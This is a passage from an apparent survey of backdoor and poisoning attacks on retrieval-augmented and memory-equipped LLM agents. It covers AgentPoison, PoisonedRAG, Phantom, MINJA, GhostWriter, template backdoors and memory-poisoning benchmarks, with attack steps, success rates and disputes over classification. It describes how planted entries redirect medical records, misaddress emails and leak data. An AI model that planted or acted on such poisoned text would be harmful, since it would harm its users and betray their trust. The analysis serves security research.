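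A high end-to-end rate can mean little here. In the same comparison, with Llama 3 and the other retriever, the trigger from the competing attack BadChain achieved full retrieval 1.2% of the time and never produced the target action, yet its end-to-end rate was 45.1%. The gain of 20 points may still include errors that the odd phrase causes by itself. The fair test, adapted from one that Shen and colleagues proposed for text classifiers, would put the triggered questions to the same agent with a clean store.

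The driving results also need some caution, because deviations were common even when full retrieval was rare. With Llama 3, GCG, a method designed for jailbreaks, achieved full retrieval in only 12.5% of cases, but 42.5% of its triggered requests led to a deviation from the correct path. AgentPoison's retrieval rate was six times as high, and its deviation rate was 54.7%. Partial retrieval may explain some of GCG's result, because a mixture of planted and clean cases counts as a failed retrieval but can still mislead the agent.

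The gap may arise because Llama 3 copied the deletion command from the planted examples without first writing the announcement that counts as the target action. Ordinary error is a poor explanation, since the medical agent has no reason to delete records when someone asks a question about them. Partial retrieval can't explain the gap either, because retrieval was complete. GPT-3.5, by contrast, nearly always announced the deletion but issued the command in only 58.3% of tests. The end-to-end rate is the more reliable measure for this agent because it counts the harmful command itself.

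Gowda repeated the attack with 1,000 synthetic memories and 5 planted ones. At least one planted entry was among the five results for every request with the trigger and for 25% of requests without it. Because one planted entry was enough to count, the 100% isn't comparable with Chen and colleagues' 81.2%. GPT-4o-mini then took the attacker's action in 20% of cases when it could only reply in text, and in 48% when it could use tools. When Gowda used Mem0, a memory product in which a language model rewrites entries before storing them, the planted entries were never retrieved. The attack depends on entries having exact positions in the embedding space, and rewriting evidently moved them.

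Newer models show the same gap between retrieving a planted entry and acting on it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, tested several models with a memory system called Letta. An agent based on GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the planted entry every time but did what the attacker wanted in only 15% of cases. An agent based on GPT-5.6-Luna retrieved it less often, in 72% of cases, but did what the attacker wanted in 46%. The language model that manages the memory changed along with the agent's own model, so the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference.

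### Poisoned stores without a secret trigger

Most attacks on retrieval don't use a secret phrase. An early one, corpus poisoning (Zhong and colleagues, 2023), plants passages of meaningless characters whose embeddings lie close to those of many different queries, so the passages are retrieved for almost everyone. In the three-dimensional example, a planted key at about $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ would have a cosine of 0.99 with requests that match either clean key.

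Getting a passage retrieved isn't enough to control the answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested corpus poisoning on three collections of questions. The attack's meaningless passages filled almost all of the search results, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 1% to 3% of the questions. Corpus poisoning also makes the system less accurate in ordinary use. When Chen and colleagues ran it against their question-answering agent with GPT-3.5, clean accuracy fell from 66.7% to 55.6%, compared with 65.7% under AgentPoison. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a more recent attack of the same family, AGGD, which searches for one passage that will be retrieved for queries from many fields.

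Zou and colleagues' own attack targets particular questions. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants texts that each have two parts. One part supports the false answer in the style of an encyclopedia or a news report. The other makes the text resemble the question. If the attacker doesn't know the retriever, this second part can be the question itself.

Zou and colleagues planted five such texts for each of 100 questions, in stores of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained the false answer. For GPT-4 with the smallest store, this method gave a rate of 97%, but the rate was 92% when they read the responses themselves.

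Both the question and the false information can be necessary in a poisoned text. On the first collection, texts with only the question filled the results but produced the false answer 3% of the time. Texts with only the false information took up about half of the results and produced the false answer 69% of the time. On the second collection, the false information was enough by itself, probably because it already resembled the question closely enough to appear in the results.

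Five texts in 2.7 million is a poisoning rate of about 0.0002%. This rate is a poor measure of the danger, because the planted texts compete only with texts that could answer the same question. In this experiment, the search gave the model five texts for each question, and on average 96% of them were planted.

This attack has no trigger, so it is closer to poisoning one fixed input than to a backdoor. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) argues that the attacker has to anticipate the exact question, which limits the attack when users phrase things unpredictably. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduces the number of planted texts to one per question but still has to target each question separately.

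The word "trigger" can be confusing here. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, uses it for the part of the planted text that makes the search retrieve it, which is in the document from the start, not in the user's input.

### Triggers that users type themselves

AgentPoison uses an artificial trigger and relies on someone to insert it. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, solve that problem by starting from a word that people already use, such as the name of a company or a celebrity. The attacker can't change how the encoder represents the word, so the work goes into the planted document. Let $p$ be that document, $q_j$ ordinary queries without the word, and $t$ the word. The attacker wants a low value of

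$$\mathcal L_{\text{ret}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\Big[\text{sim}(p,q_j)-\text{sim}(p,q_j\oplus t)\Big],$$

so that the document is similar to queries that mention the name and dissimilar to the rest. The difference between the two terms is what makes this a backdoor. Corpus poisoning tries to be similar to everything.

The attacker needs to plant only one document and needs no control over the user's questions. The document could arrive as an email attachment on a computer where the assistant searches local files, or sit on a public website that the system indexes.

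Chaudhari and colleagues tested the attack on a store of more than 8 million passages, with 25 natural queries for each trigger. The search missed the document for at most 10.7% of these queries. When the payload was a hostile opinion of the company or person, four open models produced it in 80% to 96% of the cases where the search retrieved the document, and never without the attack. Counting the missed retrievals, the attack worked on roughly 73% to 92% of all queries containing the name.

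Another payload, a refusal to answer, had rates just as high, but they partly reflect the models' normal behaviour. Gemma-7B refused 66.7% of questions about one music service with the attack and 57.3% without it. A different trigger raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 12.0% to 93.3%. Payloads that conflict more directly with safety training were harder to produce. Vicuna insulted the user in 52% of cases and Llama 3 wrote a death threat in 28%, but only after the researchers added text designed to overcome that training. Llama 3 also used an email tool to send out the retrieved passages in 64% of cases.

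The researchers then tried the attack on NVIDIA's Chat with RTX, an application that answers questions from files on a user's own computer, without knowing which retriever it used. In one demonstration, a single planted document made it write a hostile answer about a games console. In another, it displayed the emails it had retrieved when the question contained a common financial word. These demonstrations show that the attack can work on a real product, but they don't measure how often it succeeds.

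The subject of a request can be enough to select a planted text, without specially optimised wording. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of false entries in assistants' memories, found that the assistants retrieved them for 94% to 98% of requests related to the attacker's goal and for 13% to 18% of distant ones. The boundary is less sharp than with a designed trigger, but the attacker can count on users to raise the subject.

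### Triggers trained into the retriever or the model

A retriever is a trained model, so an attacker who supplies it can put part of the trigger rule in its weights. In the three-dimensional example, the attacker could train the encoder to produce a large third number for any word they chose, instead of searching for a phrase that already produces one. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, separates such attacks from those that only plant documents. Attacks through the retriever's weights require the victim to install the attacker's retriever, while AgentPoison and Phantom work on one the attacker hasn't tampered with.

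*TrojanRAG* (2024) trains the retriever to link triggers to planted texts. According to *DisarmRAG* (2025), this also changes the results of ordinary searches in ways an outsider can observe, so the attack partly fails the second objective of a backdoor. *DisarmRAG* proposes a competing attack, so its criticism may be biased, but it is plausible because retraining an encoder can also move the embeddings of clean texts.

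*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) applies the idea to programming assistants that look up code to imitate. The attacker first fine-tunes a retriever to respond to certain words, then adds a few pieces of insecure code containing those words to the store. The attack needs both steps because the rule is split between the retriever's weights and the store.

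The rule can also be entirely in the language model that reads the results. In *RAGLeak* (2026), the attacker fine-tunes that model to answer normally until a query contains the trigger, then reproduce the retrieved private documents in encoded form. The attacker does not change the retriever or the documents, so inspecting the knowledge base would not reveal the backdoor.

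## How can an outsider plant false entries in an agent's memory?

AgentPoison requires direct write access to the agent's memory store, which few outsiders have. Later attacks don't need this access because they influence what the agent itself writes there.

### An ordinary user as the attacker

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack by a regular user who can only send requests and read the answers. The attacker can't edit the memory directly or add a trigger to anyone else's request. The attack requires the agent to keep one memory for all its users. A hospital might share a records agent's memory this way so that a request solved for one doctor helps with the next doctor's. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker has to take over the victim's account.

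Suppose the attacker wants the agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's records. The ideal planted record has the form

$$\big(q_A,\;[\,b_{A\to B},\;R_B\,]\big),$$

where $q_A$ is an ordinary question about A and $R_B$ is the reasoning that would answer the same question about B. Between them comes a bridging step, $b_{A\to B}$, which claims that A's data are now stored under B. It gives the model a reason to go from a question about one patient to the records of another, much as BadChain's extra reasoning step connects a correct calculation to a wrong answer.

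The attacker can't write this record, so they have to get the agent to write it. The attacker first asks about A and adds a short explanation that A's data have moved to B's records. If the agent accepts this, it answers from B's records and stores the request with its own reasoning. The attacker then repeats the request, removing more of the explanation each time. The agent keeps switching from A to B because it retrieves the earlier requests and reasoning from memory as worked examples. By the end, the stored question looks like any other question about A, so a doctor's later question about A is likely to retrieve it.

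Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a medical-records agent, a shopping agent and an agent that answers multiple-choice questions, all based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests led the agent to produce the malicious reasoning, which the researchers counted as a successful injection. Of the later requests that mentioned the victim, 76.8% led to the same reasoning. This rate ranged from 57.0% for MIMIC-III, one of two hospital databases, to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. On requests that didn't mention the victim, performance fell by less than 2 percentage points for the medical and shopping agents and by 10 points for the multiple-choice agent.

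### Competition from correct records

Dong and colleagues mixed the attacker's requests with ordinary ones on other subjects. When they raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate stayed above 80% on the other hospital database and in the shop. They suggest that it fell on MIMIC-III because the questions there are short and similar in form for all patients, so a question about patient A can easily retrieve a correct record about someone else.

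None of the ordinary requests concerned the victim, but a real hospital's agent would probably already have correct records about patient A. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such records in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers put six correct records into the memory before the attack, two of them about the victim, the success rate dropped to 6.67% for GPT-4o-mini and to zero for Llama.

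The two models resisted at different stages. With GPT-4o-mini, the injection rate fell from 100% to 26.67%. Llama still accepted the false redirection almost every time but didn't apply it to the later question, perhaps because it copied the correct examples instead.

This experiment may exaggerate the protection, since the attacker sent only two requests, compared with 10 or 15 in the original study, although sending four made little difference. The agent also compared requests by counting the character changes needed to turn one into the other, which favours records that mention the victim's number and no other. The experiment used only one pair of patients. But both studies suggest that MINJA works best when the memory holds few records.

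### Attacks through what the agent reads

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) object to AgentPoison and MINJA because a personal assistant usually has one user, and an outsider can't talk to it. Their attacker instead sends the user an email or a calendar invitation and lets the agent process it.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, study the same kind of attacker more generally. This attacker controls some web page, document, email or tool output that the agent will read, but knows neither the model nor the contents of the memory. As with other poisoned stores, harm takes three steps: the agent must write the false entry ($W$), retrieve it in a later session ($R$) and act on it ($A$):

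$$\Pr(\text{harm})=\Pr(W)\times\Pr(R\mid W)\times\Pr(A\mid W,R).$$

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of agents that leak data to an attacker, has a label for runs in which the agent stored and recalled the false entry but never sent the data. Counting the stages separately helps to show where a defence works. If a defence reduces leaks but the agent stores as many false entries as before, it must be working at a later stage.

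Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which agents write to long-term memory.

An agent may save a false entry to its memory because text it reads contains an instruction to do so. For example, a web page might include an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip a security check, which the agent then stores as the user's preference. In a less direct version, the instruction takes effect only when the user gives a common affirmative reply, such as agreeing to a suggestion.

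Many agents also have a policy in their system prompt about what to save to memory, for instance whatever seems important. An attacker can exploit this policy without giving the agent any instructions. If a document presents a false login address as normal procedure, the agent may save the address as a useful fact. The agent may also save an invented account of a successful task and imitate it later.

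An attacker can also plant false entries through the agent's own summaries. When a conversation reaches a length limit or a session ends, the agent stores a summary of what happened. It tends to treat repeated claims as important, so the attacker repeats a false claim in several places or in different words. The attacker can also make the text long enough to reach the limit and force a summary.

Finally, some agents turn a finished task into a skill, a stored procedure for similar tasks. If the attacker has slipped an extra step into the task, the skill will include it. An agent that refines its skills after each use may then build on the malicious step, because it treats any step that ran without an error as sound.

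### Two agents with the same model

Dash and colleagues wrote 3,240 attack cases and ran them on two agents with long-term memory, OpenClaw and HERMES. Both agents used their default settings and the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, another language model judged whether the memory contained the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it did, the researchers opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent followed the instruction.

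The names of the paper's two measures are misleading. "Attack success rate" measures how often the agent wrote the false entry to memory, before the entry had done any harm. "Retrieval success rate" measures how often the agent's later behaviour reflected a stored entry, so it combines retrieval and action. On average, OpenClaw wrote the false entry in 34.25% of cases, and the entry influenced later behaviour in 17.40% of those. For HERMES, the figures were 66.67% and 64.70%.

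The table gives both rates for each kind of attack. The "both" columns give the product of the two rates, which is the share of attempted attacks that succeeded at both stages.

| Attack | OpenClaw: written | Influence, if written | Both | HERMES: written | Influence, if written | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user's reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
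| Repetition before a summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Invented past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Malicious step in a skill | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

(OpenClaw has no channel for turning tasks into skills.)

On OpenClaw, a command delayed until the user replied got into memory almost four times as often as a direct command. Yet the two succeeded about equally often overall, because OpenClaw acted on the stored direct commands more often. Comparing only the write rates would therefore make the delayed command look far more dangerous.

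The waiting command succeeded in 9.4% of cases on OpenClaw and 70.5% on HERMES, although the write rates were similar. Dash and colleagues attribute this to the way the agents load their memories. HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a false entry is always in the model's context and $\Pr(R\mid W)$ is close to 1. OpenClaw checks its memory only when the agent calls a search tool, so a false entry has no effect if the agent doesn't search.

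HERMES also has a more permissive policy about what to save to memory, which probably explains why it stored false facts nearly eight times as often as OpenClaw. It condenses its memory at 2,200 characters, roughly 350 words, which an attacker's text can easily reach.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiment compared two complete agents rather than changing one feature at a time, so it can't show how much each feature contributes. Dash and colleagues also simplified how emails, Slack messages and web pages reached the agent. They placed the attacker's text next to the user's request and labelled it untrusted, whereas a working agent would fetch it with a tool. Other models might behave differently.

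### False memories in other agents

*Hidden in Memory* calls its attack sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker hides text in a document. When a user gives the document to an assistant, the text makes the assistant store a false fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand or for uploading files to a certain address. The attacker can reuse one template for the hidden text across many documents and false facts. The researchers tested it on 700 combinations, 500 meant to change what the assistant said or believed and 200 meant to change how it used its tools.

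Torres and colleagues call their attack GhostWriter. In one of their 16 scenarios, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. The researchers tested the scenarios on five memory systems with four language models, after each agent had built up a memory from five simulated working days.

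*MemoryDojo* tests agents over a longer period. It adds the attacker's text once, to the result of a tool call, and then lets the agent continue with other tasks. The benchmark has 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks each.

The following figures show why success rates are hard to compare across these studies. The *MemoryDojo* rows are for GPT-5.6-Luna with text that the researchers hadn't optimised for the memory system.

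| Test | Wrote the false entry | Retrieved it later | Acted on it, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in Memory*: GPT-5.5, changed answers | 99.8% | 92% of related conversations | 54% |
| *Hidden in Memory*: Claude Sonnet 4.6, tool actions | 6.5% | 94% of related tasks | 60% |
| Torres and colleagues: averages | about 98% | about 94%, with two of the four models | about 60% |
| *MemoryDojo*: A-MEM, which stores linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% of later tasks | 23.4% |
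| *MemoryDojo*: Graphiti, which stores a network of facts | 98.4% | 33.4% of later tasks | 23.2% |

The 99.8% for GPT-5.5 therefore measures only the writing stage. Multiplying the three rates suggests that the attack would change the assistant's answers in about half of related conversations. The paper's own end-to-end estimates for its six models range from 41.0% to 73.9% for changed answers and from 3.0% to 66.0% for tool actions.

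Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely wrote the false entries meant to change its actions, often refusing explicitly. But it was not much safer once such an entry was in its memory, because it then acted on the entry in 60% of related tasks. The rates for the six models ranged from 60% to 89%. (The paper's introduction describes these as retrieval rates, but its results show that they measure what the agent did after retrieval.)

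The write rate also depends on the software around the model. For false entries meant to change its answers, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 99.8% to 75.0% when a separate program managed the memory. It also fell when the researchers arranged documents and memory tools as Claude's or Gemini's own applications do. In the real web interfaces, the attack planted the entry in 24 of 25 attempts with ChatGPT and 24 of 25 with Claude. The researchers chose these cases from attacks that had already worked, so the results show that the method can work on real products, but not how often it would.

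#### Why some memories resist

In GhostWriter, the false entry was least effective with ExpeL, a system that stores past courses of action. The agent acted on the entry in 28% to 63% of tests, depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think ExpeL treats a memory as an example of what someone did before, which carries less authority than a fact. But ExpeL followed an ordinary prompt injection 92% of the time, while most other systems almost never did.

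An attack can also fail because the agent is unreliable. With a small Llama model, a system called MemoryOS acted on the false entry in only 42% of tests, partly because it often failed to carry out the user's request at all.

Rewriting messages before storing them offers some protection, as it did when Gowda tried AgentPoison on Mem0. With both Mem0 and ExpeL, GhostWriter's message sometimes got lost before it was stored. *MemPoison* describes an attack on systems that rewrite messages. Its trigger resembles a name because rewriting tends to leave names intact.

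In *MemoryDojo*, the attack affected 21.0% of later tasks with A-MEM and 7.8% with Graphiti. Nearly all of this difference comes from retrieval. Graphiti can store the attacker's text word for word, but a search returns short facts about how things are related, which may leave out that text.

An attacker who knows which memory system the agent uses can make the planted text more effective. The researchers had a language model revise the text repeatedly, using feedback from trial runs. With Letta, the share of retrievals that led to the attacker's action rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. The revised text worked better on all five systems, but with Graphiti the success rate on later tasks rose by only about 2 percentage points.

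A long history of harmless conversations weakened the attack, as it did in the tests of MINJA. When the researchers filled the memory with about 50 earlier conversations and then gave the agent tasks from several fields, the attack affected none of the later tasks with Letta. The highest rate was 5.3%, with Memora, a system that can return whole past episodes. However, 45% of Memora's task sequences contained at least one affected task, so a small risk per task can still matter to someone who uses an agent every day.

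False entries can also multiply. When an agent follows one, it may record what it did, and the new record also contains the attacker's instruction. *MemoryDojo* found records of this kind in all five systems. After the researchers optimised the attacker's text, more than half of the poisoned retrievals from A-MEM, Letta and Memora included one. The model may also treat several entries that agree with each other as an established practice.

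### The user's topic as the trigger

Most of these newer attacks are triggered by a topic the user raises unprompted, whereas AgentPoison used an artificial phrase. In MINJA the trigger is the victim's name or number, and in GhostWriter it can be a request to email a colleague.

An attacker can write a false entry to match likely requests without seeing the user's future ones. In *Hidden in Memory*, a language model rewords the entry to bring its embedding closer to those of likely requests while keeping its meaning. Torres and colleagues sort a public collection of office emails into common topics and use those topics for the same purpose. When they planted a standard prompt injection instead, the agents stored it about as often as GhostWriter's messages but acted on it later in at most 16.7% of tests. The agents seldom retrieved the injection because its text had not been written to match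 a later request.

A conversation's topic works quite well as a trigger. In *Hidden in Memory*, attacks meant to change the assistant's answers succeeded end to end in at least 41.0% of related conversations and at most 1% of unrelated ones. Attacks that targeted tool actions succeeded on at most 5% of unrelated tasks.

In four of the five systems in *MemoryDojo*, agents sometimes carried out the attacker's instruction even during a task in a different field from the planted entry. An agent like HERMES loads its memory into every session, so the entry is present whatever the topic. Whether it affects an unrelated task then depends on whether the model treats it as relevant.

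## How do training-time and inference-time backdoors differ, and where do poisoned memories belong?

Training-time and inference-time backdoors can produce much the same response to a trigger, but they need different repairs. Fogel and colleagues liken their altered chat templates to an earlier attack called Virtual Prompt Injection. That attack fine-tunes a model to respond to a trigger as if the attacker's instructions came before the user's request, whereas an altered template actually inserts them there. The template can be fixed by restoring a small piece of code, but the fine-tuned model's weights have to be repaired or replaced.

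| | Training-time backdoor | Inference-time backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Where the trigger rule lies | In the model's weights | In prompts, templates, documents or memories |
| What the attacker must control | Some training data, the training run or the finished weights | Something that the running system reads or executes |
| Who supplies the trigger | The attacker or an unsuspecting user | The attacker or an unsuspecting user |
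| Cost to the attacker | From a few hundred documents to a whole training run | From one email to one altered file |
| Deployments that one act reaches | Every copy of the model, and often models built on it | Usually one system; for a template, every download of the file |
| How long it lasts | Until further training erases it or a new model replaces the old one | Until someone deletes or replaces the material |
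| Evidence it leaves | Numbers that nobody can read, and perhaps the poisoned examples | Text or code that a person can read |
| How to remove it | Repair or replace the weights | Delete the entry or restore the file |

The term "training-time" is slightly imprecise, because an attacker can also edit finished weights without training anything. Architectural backdoors, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, fit neither category well. The attacker changes the structure of the network, so the owner would have to replace that structure as well as the weights to remove the backdoor.

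### What the attacker must control

Fogel and colleagues compare their template backdoor with three other ways of getting malicious instructions into a model. An attacker can poison the model's training, change the system prompt (which requires control of the deployment), or type the instructions into the running system (direct prompt injection). The table gives their ratings for six properties an attacker would want.

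| Property | Training-time poisoning | System-prompt injection | Direct prompt injection | Template backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no access to training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Needs no control of the deployment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Needs no access to the running system | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Leaves the weights unchanged | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Survives reloading the model | Yes | No | No | Yes |
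| Costs little | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Fogel and colleagues also rate two properties related to avoiding detection, and the template backdoor has both. It is the only attack with a perfect score, but they were rating their own attack on properties they had chosen. Most of the ratings follow from how the attacks work, so any bias is in the choice of properties. They did not rate whether the trigger rule is impossible to read or whether the attack works without the victim downloading anything from the attacker. Both properties would have favoured poisoned training data, and the template backdoor has neither.

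Some of the ratings depend on the scenario. A person who posts poisoned pages on the web does not need access to a training run, only a developer who collects the pages. A malicious system prompt survives a restart if it belongs to a customised assistant, because the platform sends it again with every conversation.

The comparison omits poisoned memories, but by its criteria a false memory planted by email would do almost as well as a template. The attacker needs no access to training and no control of the deployment. The weights stay the same, and the entry survives a reload because it is stored separately. However, the attacker must get one message to the running agent.

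### Who supplies the trigger

A backdoor attacker doesn't need to control the test data if the trigger turns up in ordinary use, as a company's name in a file path or the length of a conversation can. Vassilev and colleagues write, in their part on systems such as classifiers, that backdoor attacks are the only attacks that require control of both training data and test data, but that requirement applies only to triggers like the yellow square, which someone has to stick on the sign.

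Inference-time backdoors vary in the same way. AgentPoison relies on someone to insert an odd phrase, but the payment-form trigger in a chat template appears whenever a customer checks out. Fogel and colleagues point out that the choice of trigger also determines the victims, so words from a checkout page target shoppers and a typical programmer's request targets software companies. One template can hold several triggers, each with its own payload.

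The source of the trigger therefore doesn't separate the two kinds of backdoor. It matters more for judging how practical a particular attack is.

### Cost and reach

Wang and colleagues say that test-time backdoors require far fewer resources than training-time ones because the attacker needs neither a poisoned dataset nor retraining. They add that earlier test-time attacks were less effective, and they designed their template attack to fix this.

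The claim about cost is right if the attacker pays for the training. But when an attacker publishes 250 poisoned documents, the developer pays for it. The disadvantage for this attacker is that they have to wait for a developer to collect the documents, train a model and release it, and they can't check beforehand that the backdoor will work. Someone who alters a template can download the same model as the victim, try the trigger a hundred times and publish the file only when it works.

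Poisoned pretraining data has the widest reach, because one successful attack affects everyone who uses the model. An altered template can also spread widely. Fogel and colleagues report that about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face contain GGUF files, a format that accounts for about 89.5% of the reduced-size models on the site. Their attack worked in four programs that run these files, with success rates that differed by less than 5% on average. Wang and colleagues note that several popular models have had more than ten million downloads each.

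These figures measure only the size of the market. The attack's reach depends on how many people would choose the attacker's copy over the many honest ones. A false memory reaches far fewer people, either one user or everyone who shares the agent's memory.

### How long it lasts and what it leaves behind

Switching to a different model removes a backdoor in the weights, provided the new model doesn't descend from the old one. A false memory stays in the agent's memory store after the switch, and the new model will read it. Tests of several models with the same false entries have shown that models differ in whether they act on them. Wiping an agent's memory leaves any backdoor in its weights intact.

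A template backdoor lasts as long as the file that contains it. Fogel and colleagues stress that it also passes to anyone who copies the file or builds an application on it. In that respect, it is more like a backdoor in the weights than a false memory.

Evidence of an inference-time backdoor is easier to read than evidence of a training-time one, but it is not always easy to recognise. Fogel and colleagues' altered template adds fewer than ten lines to a program that may run to hundreds, and those lines look like the ordinary conditions that templates use for other purposes. A false email address in a memory looks exactly like a correct one, and the driving cases planted in AgentPoison were genuine apart from the trigger. A training-time backdoor is stored in the model's weights, which contain no lines that an inspector could read. The poisoned training examples might reveal the attack,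 but most people who use a model have never seen its training data.

### Why published classifications disagree

Researchers classify these attacks by when the attacker acts, when the trigger appears, or what the attacker controls, so the same attack can fall into different categories.

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Data Security for Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their survey of dataset security, separate "training-only attacks" from attacks on both training and testing. Backdoors fall in the second group because the attacker plants something during training and activates it later with a trigger. By this definition, a system with clean weights can't have a backdoor. They published the survey about three years before BadChain, so they had little reason to allow for a backdoor rule that a model reads from its prompt.

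In *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) divide a model's life into five stages: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference. "Pre-training" here means the time before training starts, when an attacker can poison the data. They place backdoor attacks in the pre-training, training and inference stages. They class changes to the finished weights separately, as "weight attacks", which start after training. Two attacks could therefore make models respond identically to the same trigger but fall into different classes, because one planted the backdoor through training and the other by editing the weights directly.

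Their general formula shows why attacks on memory are hard to place in this scheme. The attacker looks for an altered input $x_\varepsilon$ and altered weights $w_\varepsilon$ that solve

$$\min_{x_\varepsilon,\,w_\varepsilon}\;\mathcal S+\mathcal C+\mathcal I.$$

The term $\mathcal S$ is small when the changes are hard to notice, $\mathcal C$ is small when the model still handles ordinary inputs correctly, and $\mathcal I$ is small when the altered input produces the attacker's answer. $\mathcal C$ and $\mathcal I$ correspond to the two objectives of a backdoor. But the formula lets the attacker change only the input or the weights, and a poisoned memory changes neither the weights nor what the user typed. A poisoned memory fits the formula only if $x$ stands for everything the model reads. The formula then no longer distinguishes a user's question from text that an attacker stored months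 earlier.

Abbasi and colleagues do have a class for injection at inference, but it mixes attacks that rely on poisoned weights with one that does not. They define the injection stage as the point at which the attacker embeds the backdoor, yet they describe the inference class as attacks that apply the trigger at inference. As a result, the input-aware attack, which generates a new pattern for each image, appears under both dataset poisoning and inference. The class also includes AdvTrojan, which needs both a poisoned model and a specially computed change to the input. In both attacks, the weights hold at least part of the rule. Only the attack on multimodal models, which stores the rule in a faint pattern in the image, leaves the weights unchanged. In their introduction, however, they describe a backdoor as an association that an attacker implants during training, which would exclude this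 attack.

Wang and colleagues come closest to dividing backdoors by where the rule is stored. Their training-time class covers malicious fine-tuning, instruction tuning and preference training, and their test-time class covers malicious context that the model reads when it runs. "Test-time" is still imprecise for their own attack, because the attacker alters the template before the victim downloads it.

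Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks mainly by stage and by what the attacker controls. They define poisoning as an attack on the training stage and treat backdoors as a form of poisoning. They call the ability to change documents that a model reads while running "resource control", and they classify attacks that use it as indirect prompt injection. These include PoisonedRAG and Phantom, whose planted document stays inactive until a question contains a chosen name. Phantom meets both objectives of a backdoor, but they don't classify it as one because nobody interfered with training. In their short section on agents, they mention memory only as a feature that an agent may have. The edition dates from March 2025, before most of the research on planting false memories.

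Surveys of agents are no more consistent. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) calls AgentPoison the first backdoor attack on RAG agents and groups it with MINJA under "backdoor & poisoning". *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) has separate categories for backdoors, data poisoning and memory poisoning, but its entry for MINJA lists the category as data poisoning and the attack name as memory poisoning. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) treats "backdoor attacks on LLM agents" and "indirect prompt injection" as two names for the same thing. That is too broad, because an email that makes an assistant immediately forward the user's messages has no trigger and never lies dormant.

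### Is a poisoned memory a backdoor?

The argument for the label is that, after the attacker has left, a false entry persists across sessions, does nothing until a matching request arrives, and affects few other requests. *MemPoison* contrasts this with jailbreaks, which affect only the current response, whereas an agent can retrieve a false memory repeatedly. *Hidden in Memory* supports the argument with its measurements for topic triggers, in which false entries rarely affected unrelated conversations.

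This argument proves less than it seems to, because every useful memory is dormant, conditional and persistent. If a user mentions a nut allergy, a good assistant doesn't bring it up until the conversation turns to food, perhaps weeks later. A poisoned entry differs only in that an attacker chose the behaviour it produces and the owner doesn't know about it. An accidental error in the memory could do the same harm without being a backdoor.

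Critics of the label can point out that there may be no secret trigger. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues requires the trigger of a trojan to be rare in normal use, so that the system stays effective and its users don't become suspicious. A request to email a colleague is anything but rare. (The same glossary treats "trojan" as interchangeable with "backdoor pattern", although it defines the former as a change to the model and the latter as a change to the input.)

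But many backdoors in weights also have triggers that anyone might produce, such as a photo of a green car or a long conversation. Ruling out false memories because their triggers are ordinary would rule out those attacks too. A backdoored system must still work normally on most requests, so a common trigger disqualifies an attack only if it prevents that. A memory entry that affects nearly everything the agent does has no real trigger and is better described as a lasting prompt injection.

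The objection that the weights are unchanged is weaker. It is decisive if you define a backdoor as a property of a trained model, as Goldblum and colleagues do. But users deal with whole systems, and a template backdoor can steal their card details even when the weights are clean. A definition restricted to weights would also exclude BadChain and altered templates, which their inventors call backdoors.

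A more interesting objection is that the field already has names for the attack. *MemoryDojo* models it as indirect prompt injection, and its notation shows where the different names come from. In one session $t_0$, the attacker adds a text $p$ to something the agent reads, such as the result $o$ of a tool call. After every session $t$, the memory system updates the memory $M$ using what happened in that session, $\tau_t$. Before every session, it retrieves the context $c_t$ that suits the new request $x_t$:

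$$\tilde o=o\,\Vert\,p,\qquad M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t),\qquad c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t).$$

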